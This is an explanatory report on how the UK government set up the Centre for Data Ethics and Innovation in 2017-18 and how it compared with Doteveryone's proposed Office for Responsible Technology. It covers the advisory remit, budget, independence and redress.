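# Doteveryone and the creation of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

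## What was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and why was it set up?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the UK government's advisory body on data and artificial intelligence. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) launched it in November 2018, with £9 million to spend over three years. Its job was to study how companies and public bodies use data, and to tell ministers where law and practice had fallen behind. The Centre could recommend action but could not make rules or impose penalties.

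Doteveryone was a British think tank that worked on responsible technology from 2015 to 2020. It wanted to change the way people make and use technology "so that it serves a fair, inclusive and sustainable democratic society", as it wrote in *Five years fighting for better tech, for everyone*. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, founded and chaired it. It was a charity and the successor to an earlier one, Go On UK. In October 2018, a month before the Centre's launch, Doteveryone proposed an independent Office for Responsible Technology. It argued that the government could create this office by radically expanding the remit ministers had given the Centre.

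### From manifesto promise to Budget

The Centre began as a promise in the Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto to create an expert "Data Use and Ethics Commission". The commission would advise regulators and Parliament and help the government develop principles and rules for handling people's data.

The idea was older than the manifesto. In a 2016 report on big data, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs, had asked for a "Council of Data Ethics" to deal with the legal and ethical problems of balancing privacy and security against public benefit. The government agreed to set one up. Later that year the committee repeated its request and also asked for a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Ministers replied in 2017 that two learned societies were already working on the matter. The committee recounted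 this history in a May 2018 report and pointed out that more than two years had passed since its first request.

The Royal Statistical Society had campaigned for a similar body, a Council for Data Ethics, since 2016, according to *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre*.

The two learned societies ministers had in mind were the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, and the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. They reported on 29 June 2017. According to the British Academy's *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), they wanted the country to adopt high-level principles, with human flourishing at the top, and to create an independent body to "steward" the whole system of data governance. The steward would monitor how organisations use data, anticipate future developments, build good practice, set standards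 and propose solutions where interests conflicted. These tasks reappear, reworded, in the Centre's eventual terms of reference. Existing regulators would stay in place, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The Commons committee complained that the academies had not tackled algorithms more generally.

Less than two weeks later, on 10 July 2017, Baroness (Dido) Harding asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had for the commission promised in the manifesto. Harding was a Conservative peer who had recently stepped down as chief executive of the internet provider TalkTalk. According to Hansard (2017), the official record of debates, she pressed for a date. She mentioned parents trying to hide their children's location from Snap Map, a feature that shows users' whereabouts, and an employer that had used robots to screen job candidates.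 Lord Ashton of Hyde, the DCMS minister in the Lords, would not give a date. He replied that the government first had to consider several reports, "particularly the Royal Society and British Academy report", and would update its thinking later in the year.

Lane Fox, speaking next, said that structural engineers cannot qualify without studying ethics, and asked whether the minister would consider putting an ethics course into computer science degrees. Lord Ashton thought it "a very good idea". Another peer asked whether the commission would cover machine learning and algorithms. Ashton replied that data ethics was "not specifically a regulatory thing, although regulation may come out of it", an early hint of the form the Centre would eventually take.

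Both Harding and Lane Fox had ties to Doteveryone at the time. Harding had been a trustee since 2016, according to her official profile, UK Parliament's *Baroness Harding of Winscombe*. In July she referred only to her "digital interests" in the Lords register. She named Doteveryone on 7 September 2017, in a debate that Lane Fox had called, and again on 11 December. Parallel Parliament's *35 Baroness Harding of Winscombe debates*, a collection of her speeches, includes both declarations. These ties are weak evidence of influence, because Harding was asking about a promise that her own party had already made, and Lane Fox's question was about university courses rather than the commission's design.

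The academies kept working on what a steward should do. At a seminar on 16 October 2017, which the British Academy and Royal Society wrote up in *Data management and use*, participants identified a need for someone to coordinate across the many regulators. They also identified a gap in data protection law, which stops applying once an organisation has anonymised personal data, even though companies can still draw conclusions from the anonymised data and act on them.

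The Chancellor announced the Centre in the Budget of 22 November 2017. The UK government described it as a "world-first advisory body" for safe and ethical innovation in AI and data-driven technologies. Its name now included "Innovation" as well as "Ethics", and it would mainly advise the government itself, whereas the commission proposed in the manifesto was to advise regulators and Parliament. Five days later ministers published their Industrial Strategy, which added an AI Council of outside experts and a government Office for AI to support it.

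Several organisations believed their work had influenced the announcement. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable funder of social research that had backed the academies' recommendation, said in its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) that the recommendation had "in part led to" the announcement. Ottoline Leyser, the scientist who co-chaired the academies' project, told a Lords committee chairman that the Centre "reflects our recommendations". In the same letter, Leyser (2017) wrote that an independent convention on data ethics, which the Nuffield Foundation was planning, could take the long view of fundamental questions, while the Centre, being close to government, was better placed to deal with near-term problems and advise on legislation. The Nuffield plan took shape in 2018 as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a £5 million venture. Its partners meant it to complement the Centre,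 the Royal Statistical Society reported in *RSS helps launch Ada Lovelace Institute for data ethics*.

Ministers gave much the same account of the Centre's origins as the organisations that had lobbied for it, which matters because lobbyists tend to claim credit for what they campaigned for. In the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), ministers traced the Centre to the manifesto and to earlier calls from the academies, the Commons committee and the Royal Statistical Society. An annex lists fourteen reports and initiatives that helped to shape the design, including a 2016 proposal by the innovation foundation Nesta for a "machine intelligence commission". Doteveryone is not on the list, and its own proposal was not published until four months after the consultation.

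### The chair, the consultation and the board

In April 2018 the UK government announced that an interim Centre would start work straight away, while officials settled the design of a permanent one. On 13 June the government confirmed Roger Taylor as chair in *Huge boost to UK's data capability*. Taylor had co-founded the healthcare data company Dr Foster and was chair of Ofqual, the exams regulator for England.

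A public consultation on the Centre's role opened the same day and ran for twelve weeks, to 5 September. Ministers asked eight questions, on topics ranging from the Centre's objectives to the legal powers it might need. More than 100 organisations and individuals replied, including Microsoft, DeepMind, the ICO and Asthma UK. Six organisations, including the consumer group Which? and the Confederation of British Industry, hosted roundtables. Doteveryone published its plan for the Office after the consultation closed but before the government responded.

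The UK government published its response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), on 20 November 2018. Jeremy Wright, who had replaced Matt Hancock as Secretary of State at DCMS, made what the department called "limited changes" to the June proposals. The Centre would begin as an advisory committee of DCMS. Ministers intended to put it on a statutory footing later, through an Act of Parliament setting out its existence and powers.

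Wright named the board on the same day. The UK government's *Stellar new board appointed* lists eleven members under Taylor, with two-year terms from 26 November. They included the Bishop of Oxford, the fertility scientist Robert Winston, the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi, and Patricia Hodgson, former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. Several members came from business, including Kriti Sharma, who ran AI at the software company Sage. Ministers expected members to work two to three days a month.

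### What ministers asked the Centre to do

The terms of reference, the document that lists the Centre's functions, set out three.

- **Analyse and anticipate.** The Centre would look for risks and opportunities in the use of data and AI. One task was to review existing regulation for gaps, and the treatment of anonymised data that had worried the academies' seminar is the sort of gap such a review might find. The Centre would also do horizon scanning, which is organised work to spot technologies and their risks before they are widespread.
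- **Agree and articulate best practice.** Here the Centre would work with industry, public services and consumers on standards and codes of conduct. A concrete task was to identify and assess ethical ways for organisations to share data. One candidate was the "data trust", an arrangement under which, say, a council could safely share its food-recycling data with a start-up.
- **Advise on the need for action.** The Centre would publish recommendations to government on policy and legislation, and give regulators expert advice on where the use of data and AI might do harm.

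In the June draft, ministers proposed that the Centre's work on best practice should include setting "high-level ethical principles" for the deployment of data and AI, but this task was left out of the final terms. Principles had been the academies' first recommendation and part of the manifesto promise, so the omission is a larger change than the phrase "limited changes" suggests. The Centre's remaining work was mostly finding, convening and recommending.

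Ministers also chose the first two subjects. *CDEI review of online targeting* confirmed that the Chancellor had commissioned the Centre in the October 2018 Budget to study online targeting, which means using data to shape what people see and do online. Companies can infer much about a person's behaviour and emotions from data, and can use it to recommend products the person will like, or to narrow the person's choices and steer them in harmful ways. The second subject was bias in decisions that organisations make with algorithms. An algorithm that learns from past decisions can pick up and strengthen the prejudices in them, and the government had already given the example of automated tools that reproduce inequities in criminal justice. The government expected an interim update on both projects in the summer of 2019.

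### Why an adviser and not a regulator

The main reason ministers gave was that Britain already had plenty of regulators. In its consultation paper, the UK government argued that the application of a technology often needs governing, rather than the technology itself. Financial regulation, for instance, already had safeguards for algorithmic trading. Any new powers needed over data or AI would probably go to an existing regulator, whether it covered one sector or, like the ICO, several. The Centre was to find gaps in regulation and advise on how to close them. Ministers were also wary of regulation itself. They wrote that too much of it would "stifle innovation", and they saw an ethical duty to avoid that.

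Lord Ashton added a constitutional reason when he took questions in the Lords on 21 November 2018. According to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), he said the government had "deliberately" made the Centre an advisory body because policy is the government's responsibility and nobody should be confused about whom to hold accountable for it. He also wanted to move quickly. Participants in the academies' seminar had held up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research, as a model of early action. Lord Ashton thought the comparison imperfect, since much of the thinking about embryology had come before the science, while AI was already in use. On this view, it was better to set up an adviser first and work out its legal powers later. As far as he knew, the Centre had no power even to demand information.

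The choice to make the Centre an advisory body had support. The academies had asked for a steward that would leave existing regulators in place, the manifesto had promised a commission to "advise", and most people who answered the consultation agreed that the Centre should not become a regulator. But relying on existing regulators works only if they can act in time on the Centre's findings, and Leyser had warned a year earlier that they lacked the agility. She wrote that, under the current system, individual grievances about new technologies apparently had to reach a critical point before anyone could clear up the uncertainty.

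Liam Byrne, Labour's shadow digital minister, criticised the same weakness when the government announced the board. He welcomed the Centre, but the UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* reports his argument that if the Centre only wrote voluntary codes and published best practice, it would not stop online hate speech or data breaches, or keep new algorithms from "coding old injustices into new injustices".

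## What new regulatory body did Doteveryone propose?

The Office for Responsible Technology would have strengthened existing regulators, gathered evidence on the effects of digital technology, and helped people get redress when technology harmed them. In the year before it settled on this design, Doteveryone argued against a single technology regulator, then campaigned for one, then dropped the idea.

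### From a system to a regulator

Rachel Coldicutt, Doteveryone's chief executive, set out the first position in September 2017, while ministers were planning a Digital Charter for life online. In Doteveryone's *How do you solve a problem like technology?* (2017), she argued that the idea of a single regulatory body was based on a misunderstanding of how technology works. Such a body would treat technologies such as end-to-end encryption as fixed things that officials could name and stop. Technologists would take that as a challenge and try again in another form.

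Coldicutt preferred a "systems approach" with eight parts: shared global values on the model of the Geneva Convention, a digitally capable government, modernised regulators, accessible ombudsmen (officials who settle complaints without a court) and consumer groups, campaigning, public understanding, responsible workers and investors, and consumer choice. The parts could develop at different speeds, and some could make up for weakness in others, so work could start before the whole system was in place.

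Six months later, Doteveryone wanted a regulator after all. The press had just reported how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had exploited Facebook users' data. Doteveryone's *Internet regulation is a vital part of innovation* (2018) pointed out that Facebook had closed the feature involved three years earlier, which showed how late accountability came. It called for an independent regulator that could examine companies' business models, metrics and algorithms "in real time" and test new algorithms for human-rights failings as engineers test for bugs. A levy on technology companies could help pay for the regulator.

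In April, Doteveryone's *Accountability in the digital age* (2018) invited outside views on how such a regulator should work. Digital companies cut across sectors, so no sectoral regulator could cover everything they did, and Parliament passed laws too slowly to keep up. On 8 May, Coldicutt made the case in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications' inquiry, *The internet* (2018). She thought self-regulation was insufficient, but she did not want ministers to do all the regulating, because the government's own views of the internet probably needed regulating too. She said that big technology companies, emerging technology and public-sector technology each needed a slightly different approach.

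Doteveryone published a green paper (a discussion document) on 25 May. In *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, Jacob Ohrvik-Stott and Catherine Miller (2018) drew on conversations with people from organisations including Google, Nesta and the ICO. They found that regulators tended to act after the damage was done. The Electoral Commission, for example, reported on campaign finance after the vote was over. Regulators also judged outcomes and seldom looked at how companies designed their products. Their focus on individual rights left less attention for harms that show up only across large groups of people, such as discrimination by algorithms.

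Some practices had no effective overseer. Targeted advertising fell partly within the remits of both the ICO and the advertising regulator, but neither was looking at it directly. Competition regulators had long used consumer prices to judge whether a market was healthy, but prices are of little use for judging a service that collects people's data instead of charging them money. The Commons Science and Technology Committee later quoted the green paper's description of British rules as a "patchwork" in a report on UK Parliament's website.

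The toughest remedy in the green paper came from environmental law. The Environment Agency can issue "stop notices", which halt an activity until the operator shows that it is safe. A technology regulator with similar powers could make a company suspend an algorithm until someone had tested it for bias. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller also discussed a "duty of care", an idea from the former civil servant William Perrin. It would require platforms to prevent harm to users and show what steps they were taking. They warned that small companies might need lighter rules, because heavy duties would favour established firms that could afford to comply.

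### Why Doteveryone dropped the single regulator

The October report, by Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt, kept the green paper's main title but had a new subtitle, *Capacity, Evidence and Redress*. Ohrvik-Stott presented it on 10 October in Doteveryone's *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology*, and described it as a significant departure from the first idea, a single "command-and-control" regulator for the whole internet. "Command-and-control" usually means setting rules and punishing those who break them.

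Doteveryone had come to think that a single digital regulator could not work, because digital technology now reached every regulator's sector. Miller had given an example in September, in Doteveryone's *Catching child killers and other problems good tech regulation can help to solve*. Police investigating a teenager's murder wanted access to a suspect's Facebook account and had to use a slow process for requesting information held under US jurisdiction. A regulator of social media content would have been little help, because the problem belonged to criminal justice, just as automated lending belongs to financial regulation and online campaigning to electoral law. Doteveryone quoted the technologist Richard Pope's comment that one regulator for everything digital would "end up being the regulator of everything".

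This was partly a return to Coldicutt's 2017 position, and a smaller change than Ohrvik-Stott's wording suggests. The green paper had already tasked its regulator with advising other regulators, building their expertise and looking ahead for them, and had stated that no single regulator could deliver accountability alone. The larger difference was in powers over companies, as the Office's functions do not include the stop notice for suspect algorithms.

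The argument is a good one against a regulator of everything, but it does not show that Britain needed another body. Ministers could have accepted it and given existing regulators more money and staff. Doteveryone answered that the UK had about 90 regulators and technical specialists were expensive, so it was unreasonable to expect every regulator to employ its own. Pooling the specialists would be cheaper, and a central body could spot problems that fell between regulators' remits.

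### The survey and the interviews

Doteveryone's evidence of public demand came from a survey by the research company BritainThinks, which Doteveryone published in February 2018. According to Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018), BritainThinks surveyed 2,038 internet users online in December 2017 and telephoned another 500 people who were not regular users. It weighted the answers to match the British adult population by gender, age and region, and adjusted for the share of adults who were not regular users. Before the survey, it ran focus groups with 32 people from Watford and Leeds. The BBC funded the research.

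Half the respondents thought the internet had made life a lot better for people like themselves, while only 12% saw a very positive effect on society. The survey also asked who should enforce rules to make online companies treat customers, staff and society fairly. Of the respondents, 66% chose government, 61% the companies themselves and 60% an independent body. These figures add up to 187%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The survey is therefore no evidence that the public preferred an independent body to government.

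Coldicutt described the result a little differently to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications. She said that over 60% wanted a consumer body, and that people had a lot of faith in the idea of turning to something like Which?. But a respondent could want a consumer champion without wanting a body that enforces rules.

In the green paper, Ohrvik-Stott and Miller added that only 36% of respondents thought government could currently address their problems with the internet. The February report did not include this result. At the October launch, Doteveryone also cited findings from the same research programme that 92% would like a single place to find out their rights online, but only 28% felt they knew where to go for help.

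These numbers are good evidence that people felt lost and doubted the government's ability to help them, but weak evidence for the Office in particular. A well-publicised website or helpline might satisfy most of the 92%. The 36% figure measures confidence in government as it stood, not whether people would have trusted a new public body more. BritainThinks also did the survey before the Cambridge Analytica scandal and ten months before Doteveryone published its design for the Office, so respondents could not have been judging it.

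The 48 interviews behind the October report are more direct evidence of whether regulators needed help. They averaged 45 minutes, and the interviewees included regulators, lawyers, human rights groups, consumer advocates and technologists, who know the limits of a regulator's powers. The interviews showed, for instance, that some regulators were nervous about overstepping when they asked for new powers, which a public survey would not have uncovered.

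Still, interviews with specialists cannot show how common a problem is across 90 regulators or how much harm it causes, and some of the groups interviewed might expect to benefit from a body that funded research and supported consumers. But the research changed the authors' minds about the single regulator, so they weren't just collecting endorsements for a finished plan.

### Empowering regulators

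Ohrvik-Stott explained the Office's three functions in separate posts over the following weeks. To see how they might apply, suppose a lender's algorithm charges women more interest than men in the same financial position. This case combines two of Doteveryone's own examples, mortgage algorithms and algorithms that discriminate by gender.

The first function was to make existing regulators more capable. In Doteveryone's post on this function, *The Office for Responsible Technology*, Ohrvik-Stott proposed that the Office lead independent reviews of regulators' powers, resources, governance and remits, and publish recommendations to Parliament on what to change or what new bodies to create. The head of Ofcom had recently pointed out that nobody regulated content on social media, but Ofcom could not step outside its remit without direction from Parliament. An outside reviewer could press for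 a change in remit without seeming to seek power for itself.

The Office would also be a hub of expertise in subjects that many regulators deal with, such as cyber security and the testing of algorithms. It would bring regulators together to work on problems that cross sectors, and arrange secondments between regulators, technology companies, universities and civil society. Even the ICO, the regulator closest to the subject, lacked technical staff. Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, told MPs that the ICO had asked him many questions a database engineer would not have needed to ask.

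The remaining part of this function was horizon scanning. The Office would warn regulators of coming risks, such as the threat quantum computing poses to security, and help them set up their own foresight teams. Doteveryone cited the financial and fertility regulators as examples of bodies that already looked ahead.

In the mortgage case, the Office would first check whether the financial regulator had the legal power to inspect the lender's algorithm. If the regulator lacked that power, the Office would recommend that Parliament grant it. If the regulator had the power but nobody able to do the inspection, the Office's specialists would work alongside the regulator's staff. Ideally, horizon scanning would have alerted the regulator before lenders adopted the software.

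### Informing the public and policymakers

The second function was to supply evidence. Ohrvik-Stott complained of "policymaking by anecdote and outrage", and the launch post gave proposals to ban mobile phones in schools as an example. In another of Doteveryone's *The Office for Responsible Technology* posts, Ohrvik-Stott said the Office would first collect existing research from universities and others. Where there was too little, it would do its own studies or pay for outside ones. It would also evaluate remedies, such as attempts to "inoculate" people against misinformation.

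Companies own much of the data needed for research, so Doteveryone wanted the Office to have statutory powers to compel the owners of digital technology to hand over information. The Office would share this information confidentially where necessary to protect intellectual property. This was one of the strongest powers Doteveryone proposed, and it would require an Act of Parliament because ministers could not grant it by publishing terms of reference.

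The Office would also consult the public about values, such as how to weigh free speech against freedom from abuse, or whether to automate care work. The resulting principles would guide regulators on harms that did not fit a narrow idea of consumer welfare. Public information campaigns would cover immediate dangers like data breaches and less immediate issues like how companies personalise and fund their services. Doteveryone did not expect campaigns to be enough on their own, since an average person would need 250 hours a year to read all the terms and conditions they encounter online.

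A woman may not know that her mortgage is overpriced, because she sees only her own rate. In the BritainThinks survey, just 21% of people realised that their data might determine the price a company charged them. Under the second function, researchers at the Office could require lenders to disclose the rates they had offered, then compare the rates for men and women with similar finances. If the researchers found a widespread gap, the regulator would have its evidence, and the Office could tell borrowers what to look for.

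### Supporting people to seek redress

Companies would handle most complaints themselves. *The Office for Responsible Technology* (2018), Ohrvik-Stott's Doteveryone post on redress, cited Ofcom and ICO research estimating that 45% of UK adults had experienced some form of online harm, far too many for one public body to deal with. The Office would set standards for complaints handling and check that companies met them.

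Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, quoted the details from the full October report in *Regulating for Responsible Technology*. The checks would consist of twice-yearly reports on complaints handling and spot checks on individual cases. The Office would rate each company's process, and the company would have to display the rating prominently. The Office could impose sanctions on companies that seriously and consistently failed to provide redress.

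If a company did not resolve a complaint, the user could turn to "backstop" mediation. Depending on the sector, an existing ombudsman, a new one or the Office itself would take the case. Industry would pay, which would give companies a reason to settle complaints earlier. Doteveryone wanted binding decisions because businesses took part in only 6% of cases when participation was voluntary. For companies based abroad, it suggested international enforcement agreements or a legal representative in the UK, and softer pressure such as trust marks and public warnings.

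The borrower would complain first to her lender and, if that failed, to the financial ombudsman, which would have new powers to deal with algorithms. Or the Office might take the case and commission an independent audit of the algorithm, as the October report proposed for a similar complaint about racial bias. If the audit confirmed the discrimination, any remedy she won should be open, through collective redress, to everyone else the algorithm had overcharged. As part of its first function, the Office would also report a spike in such complaints to the financial regulator.

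Open Rights Group saw value in a central body that developed policy and helped regulators, but doubted that it should also handle complaints. Financial and competition law largely determine whether a lending practice is lawful, and it was unclear how effectively a regulator for all technology could intervene. Social media disputes were harder. Martin Lewis, a consumer finance journalist, was suing Facebook over fake adverts that used his image, and the dispute also involved the advertiser. Mediation works best when everyone wants a settlement, which a fraudulent advertiser may not. A state body that enforced platforms' own rules could also end up restricting speech that the law allows.

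These objections apply much more strongly to the redress function than to the other two, and Doteveryone was also least sure of this part. It left open who would handle complaints in each sector, and Ohrvik-Stott conceded that many of the ideas were "unproven in the UK".

Doteveryone estimated that the Office would cost about £37 million a year to run. In the launch post, it said the figure was based on "existing analogous bodies", which it didn't name, and predicted that greater public trust and responsible innovation would return a hundred times that amount. That implies benefits of £3.7 billion a year, but the post includes no calculation to support this. The running cost is best treated as a rough estimate, particularly because the number of disputes reaching the Office would depend on how many cases it passed to ombudsmen.

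## What did Doteveryone say about the Centre, and how did its own proposal differ?

In May 2018, Doteveryone expected the Centre to lead on ethics while a separate regulator held companies and government to account. By October, Doteveryone wanted ministers to turn the Centre into the Office.

### Doteveryone's statements, May to November 2018

In the green paper of 25 May, Ohrvik-Stott and Miller expected the Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute to lead on ethics, building on the many existing ethical frameworks for data and AI. Many of the people they consulted thought that persuasion and collaboration suited ethics, but that fundamental rights needed the law. An advisory Centre could therefore help work out ethical standards, but somebody else would have to act when an organisation broke them. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller suggested that a regulator could audit organisations against ethical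 codes, and that a "digital standards panel" could investigate breaches, mediate, and publish case studies for others to learn from.

Doteveryone wanted its proposed regulator to sit outside government, for two reasons. Public services were starting to share data and automate decisions, so government needed the same scrutiny as industry. Jack Stilgoe of University College London had also told Doteveryone that governments often don't think beyond the next election, which makes them worse at horizon scanning. The Centre did not meet this condition, because ministers planned to start it inside DCMS.

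The green paper also includes a warning about starting from nothing, from the Corsham Institute, a not-for-profit organisation that answered Doteveryone's call for views. The institute pointed out that new bodies for the ethics of technology were already on the way, and added that creating a regulator with a broad remit was "no small task".

By 10 October Doteveryone had decided to build on the Centre. In the post that launched its proposal for the Office, Doteveryone argued that the government should use the political momentum from initiatives such as the Centre to create the Office. It said ministers would have to "radically rethink and expand the remit and ambition of the Centre" so it could take on the Office's responsibilities. The government's consultation had closed five weeks earlier, but ministers did not publish their decisions for another six weeks. Doteveryone's online index of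 its posts on regulation lists no reply to the consultation.

The launch post does not explain how the conversion would work. Ministers would have had to decide, for example, whether a body that gave them policy advice should also settle disputes between companies and the public. The three later posts on the Office's functions do not mention the Centre. Doteveryone seems to have treated the Centre mainly as a political opportunity and put its effort into designing the Office.

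Ministers announced their decisions on 20 November and did not expand the remit in the way Doteveryone wanted. Nine days later, in Doteveryone's *Let's prove tech companies wrong on regulation* (2018), Miller described an event in Parliament about the Office and did not mention the Centre either. The speakers agreed that technology companies needed more regulation, but not all were sure it required a new body. Damian Collins, who chaired the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport, was open to Ofcom and the ICO doing the work. Chi Onwurah, a Labour shadow minister, praised Doteveryone's recommendations but said the government should have produced them itself, and long before.

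Harding, the Doteveryone trustee, compared the question to one she had faced in business, whether to put all of a company's digital work in one place or spread it across every department. She said regulation needed both a focus "that is only about tech" and change in every regulator.

### How the two designs compared

The table sets the Centre, as the UK government constituted it in November 2018, beside the Office that Doteveryone described that autumn.

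| | The Centre | The Office |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Data and AI | Digital technology in general, including social media |
| Relation to regulators | Expert advice to regulators; recommendations to government on gaps | A shared pool of specialists; reviews of regulators' powers, with recommendations to Parliament |
| Power to compel information | None at launch | A statutory power over the owners of digital technology |
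| Public information | Public debate and consultation; no large literacy campaigns | Urgent warnings and long-term campaigns |
| Redress | None | Audits of complaints handling, backstop mediation and collective redress |
| Budget | £9 million over three years | About £37 million a year |
| Accountability | Chair answers to the Secretary of State and agrees the work programme with him | Independent body |

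The two designs were most alike in their analytical work. Both bodies would review existing regulation for gaps, look for emerging issues, advise regulators, commission research and ask the public for its views. In the mortgage case, either body could have found that the financial regulator lacked the power to inspect the lender's algorithm. Much of what Doteveryone wanted to do for regulators was therefore already in the Centre's terms of reference.

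The reviews had different purposes, though. Ministers asked the Centre to look for barriers to ethical innovation as well as gaps in regulation, and to consider how its advice might affect the UK's appeal to investors. Doteveryone noted that the Better Regulation Executive, a government unit, already looked for outdated rules that cost businesses money. It wanted the Office to use similar tools for a broader social purpose. Doteveryone reported that some of the people it consulted had complained that regulators' innovation schemes favoured technology with economic potential over technology with social benefits. With such different instructions, the Centre and the Office could study the same rules and disagree about which ones to change.

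The Centre also had much less money. Its budget averaged £3 million a year, about a twelfth of the £37 million Doteveryone estimated for the Office. Respondents to the consultation remarked that the Centre's activities were ambitious for its modest budget. Lord Ashton told the Lords that he expected the money to be enough. Part of the difference in budget is that the Office would also have handled complaints and run campaigns. Doteveryone's launch post does not break down its estimate by function, so it does not allow a comparison of spending on the work the two bodies had in common.

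In its June consultation, the UK government suggested that the Centre might eventually need a power to request information from businesses, regulators, public bodies or government departments. That would require further legislation and probably another consultation. Doteveryone considered it essential for the Centre to have this power from the start.

Two disputes that year support Doteveryone on this point. In January, Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner and head of the ICO, described one of them to the Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2018). She was investigating the use of data in political campaigns and had served a legal notice on the political party UKIP to get information from it, and the matter was before a tribunal. In the other, Collins's committee used Parliament's Serjeant-at-Arms to secure documents about Facebook's practices after failing to get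 straight answers from the company. If a regulator and a parliamentary committee had to use formal powers to seek information, an adviser with no legal power would probably learn only what companies were willing to tell it. This mattered for the Centre's first projects because companies hold much of the evidence on how they target people online.

The government refused to extend the Centre's remit to public information. A minority of consultation respondents had asked for the Centre to run education and data literacy campaigns. Ministers replied that this was out of scope and that other organisations, inside and outside government, had better resources and more expertise for it. The Centre might at most advise on what form such campaigns should take. This reply to respondents does not show what ministers thought of Doteveryone's plan, if they had considered it.

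The refusal is reasonable for urgent warnings. Doteveryone itself wanted the Office to issue them together with the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre, which already worked in this area. The refusal is less convincing for long-term campaigns, because ministers did not name an organisation to run them.

The Centre's remit did not include redress. A borrower who suspected that an algorithm had overcharged her could not bring her case to the Centre, although its study of bias might eventually lead to better rules for people like her. Doteveryone wanted the Office to check complaints handling, including by testing whether companies' AI tools caught offensive material. The Office would also take over the government's planned transparency reports for social media companies, and its sanctions might include warning notices and fines. Doteveryone described the relationship with companies as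 collaborative, but a body that can audit and fine companies does part of a regulator's job.

### How independent was the Centre?

The Centre was a DCMS advisory committee staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair was accountable to the Secretary of State for its performance and had to agree its annual work programme with him.

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, welcomed the Centre but asked who an independent body would be accountable to. According to Hansard, Lord Ashton replied that the Secretary of State would agree the work plan, but after that "what the centre says will not be up to him". He added that once ministers had given the Centre a subject, it was not for them to say exactly what it should consider.

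This arrangement protected the Centre's conclusions better than its choice of subjects. For example, if a government department used an algorithm to decide which benefit claims to investigate, and the Secretary of State had agreed to a study of it, the Centre could publish criticism that embarrassed the department. But he could also leave the study out of the work programme. Scrutiny of the public sector was one of Doteveryone's main reasons for wanting a regulator outside government. The Centre had only just begun, so the minister's control over its subjects was a weakness in its design, not evidence that ministers had interfered.

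Ministers themselves said independence would come later. In January Margot James, the digital minister, told the Science and Technology Committee that she aimed to give the Centre a statutory footing within two years. On 20 November she told the Commons that it "will become independent", with legislation to follow when parliamentary time allowed, according to the UK government's statement. She intended it to be "totally independent of the Government in due course", according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

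The government's response repeatedly called the new Centre "interim" and "pre-statutory". The Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a body for technology lawyers, mistakenly told its readers on 21 November, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018), that the Centre was already "on a statutory footing".

A statutory footing would have stopped ministers from abolishing the Centre on their own, but it would not have guaranteed the Centre's independence, because an Act could still have let the Secretary of State approve the work programme. In its *Response to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's consultation* (2018), the Academy of Medical Sciences asked for assurances that a statutory footing would not compromise the Centre's independence. It also suggested funding from several sources and sectors, because the source of the money could affect how independent the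 Centre appeared. Industry funding would have been a problem too, because charities and academics who answered the consultation were already worried that the Centre could not challenge unethical practice while it kept close links with business.

Ministers offered two safeguards for the interim period, which they presented as improvements on their June proposals. The government would respond to the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months, and the Centre would write an annual report for the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament.

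The six-month limit was a clear improvement on the June plan, which had promised only a yearly response. It applied to every department, so the Ministry of Defence could not ignore advice just because DCMS had commissioned it. But the final terms still only required departments to reply, whereas James had told MPs in January that, once the new bodies in this field became independent, departments would "have to defer to their rulings".

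The annual report was a more doubtful gain. In the June draft, ministers expected the Centre to "report regularly to Parliament on the adequacy of the regulatory landscape". They dropped this from the final terms and added an annual report on the Centre's recommendations, activities and progress, which would go to the Secretary of State first. The Centre would still publish a broader assessment of how the country governed data, but the first was due only at the end of the interim phase. Parliament would therefore get a regular account of the Centre's work, but not a regular judgement on whether regulation was good enough, the question Doteveryone most wanted answered.

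Doteveryone's posts are vague about the same issues. In them, Doteveryone called the Office independent and wanted it to publish recommendations to Parliament, but did not say who would appoint its head, approve its programme or dismiss its leaders for poor performance. At the November event Stephen Gilbert, then chair of the Lords Communications Committee's inquiry into internet regulation, warned that regulating by broad principles could give regulators too much power, and that Parliament would need ways to hold them to account. His warning also applies to the Office, which would have helped to write such principles.

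### What other organisations wanted

Few organisations that answered the consultation wanted changes as large as Doteveryone proposed. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) agreed with the Centre's role and draft terms of reference, and thought changes "should only be modest". It wanted the Centre to report to Parliament and, ideally, to work with the most relevant select committee. The institute was planning its own long-term research outside government and expected the Centre to deal with more immediate questions, so it had less reason than Doteveryone to want the Centre to do everything. Businesses tended to prefer voluntary codes to new regulation, and some complained that the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation.

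The British Academy and Royal Society took a position between the government's and Doteveryone's. Their 2017 report had called for a steward independent of government, industry, academia and civil society, a standard the interim Centre could not meet. But they supported ministers on the Centre's powers. They thought a statutory body without regulatory power was a good balance, since organisations might be reluctant to talk to a regulator. If regulators turned out to be ignoring the Centre, the law might require them to consult it and take account of its recommendations. The academies compared this to the Digital Economy Act 2017, which requires certain bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before changing how they collect data.

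This would have been a less demanding way to address one of Doteveryone's worries. A regulator could still have rejected the Centre's advice, but only after considering it. The duty would not have helped people with complaints or helped the Centre get information from companies. The academies did accept that the Centre might need to carry out some functions itself if nobody else could.

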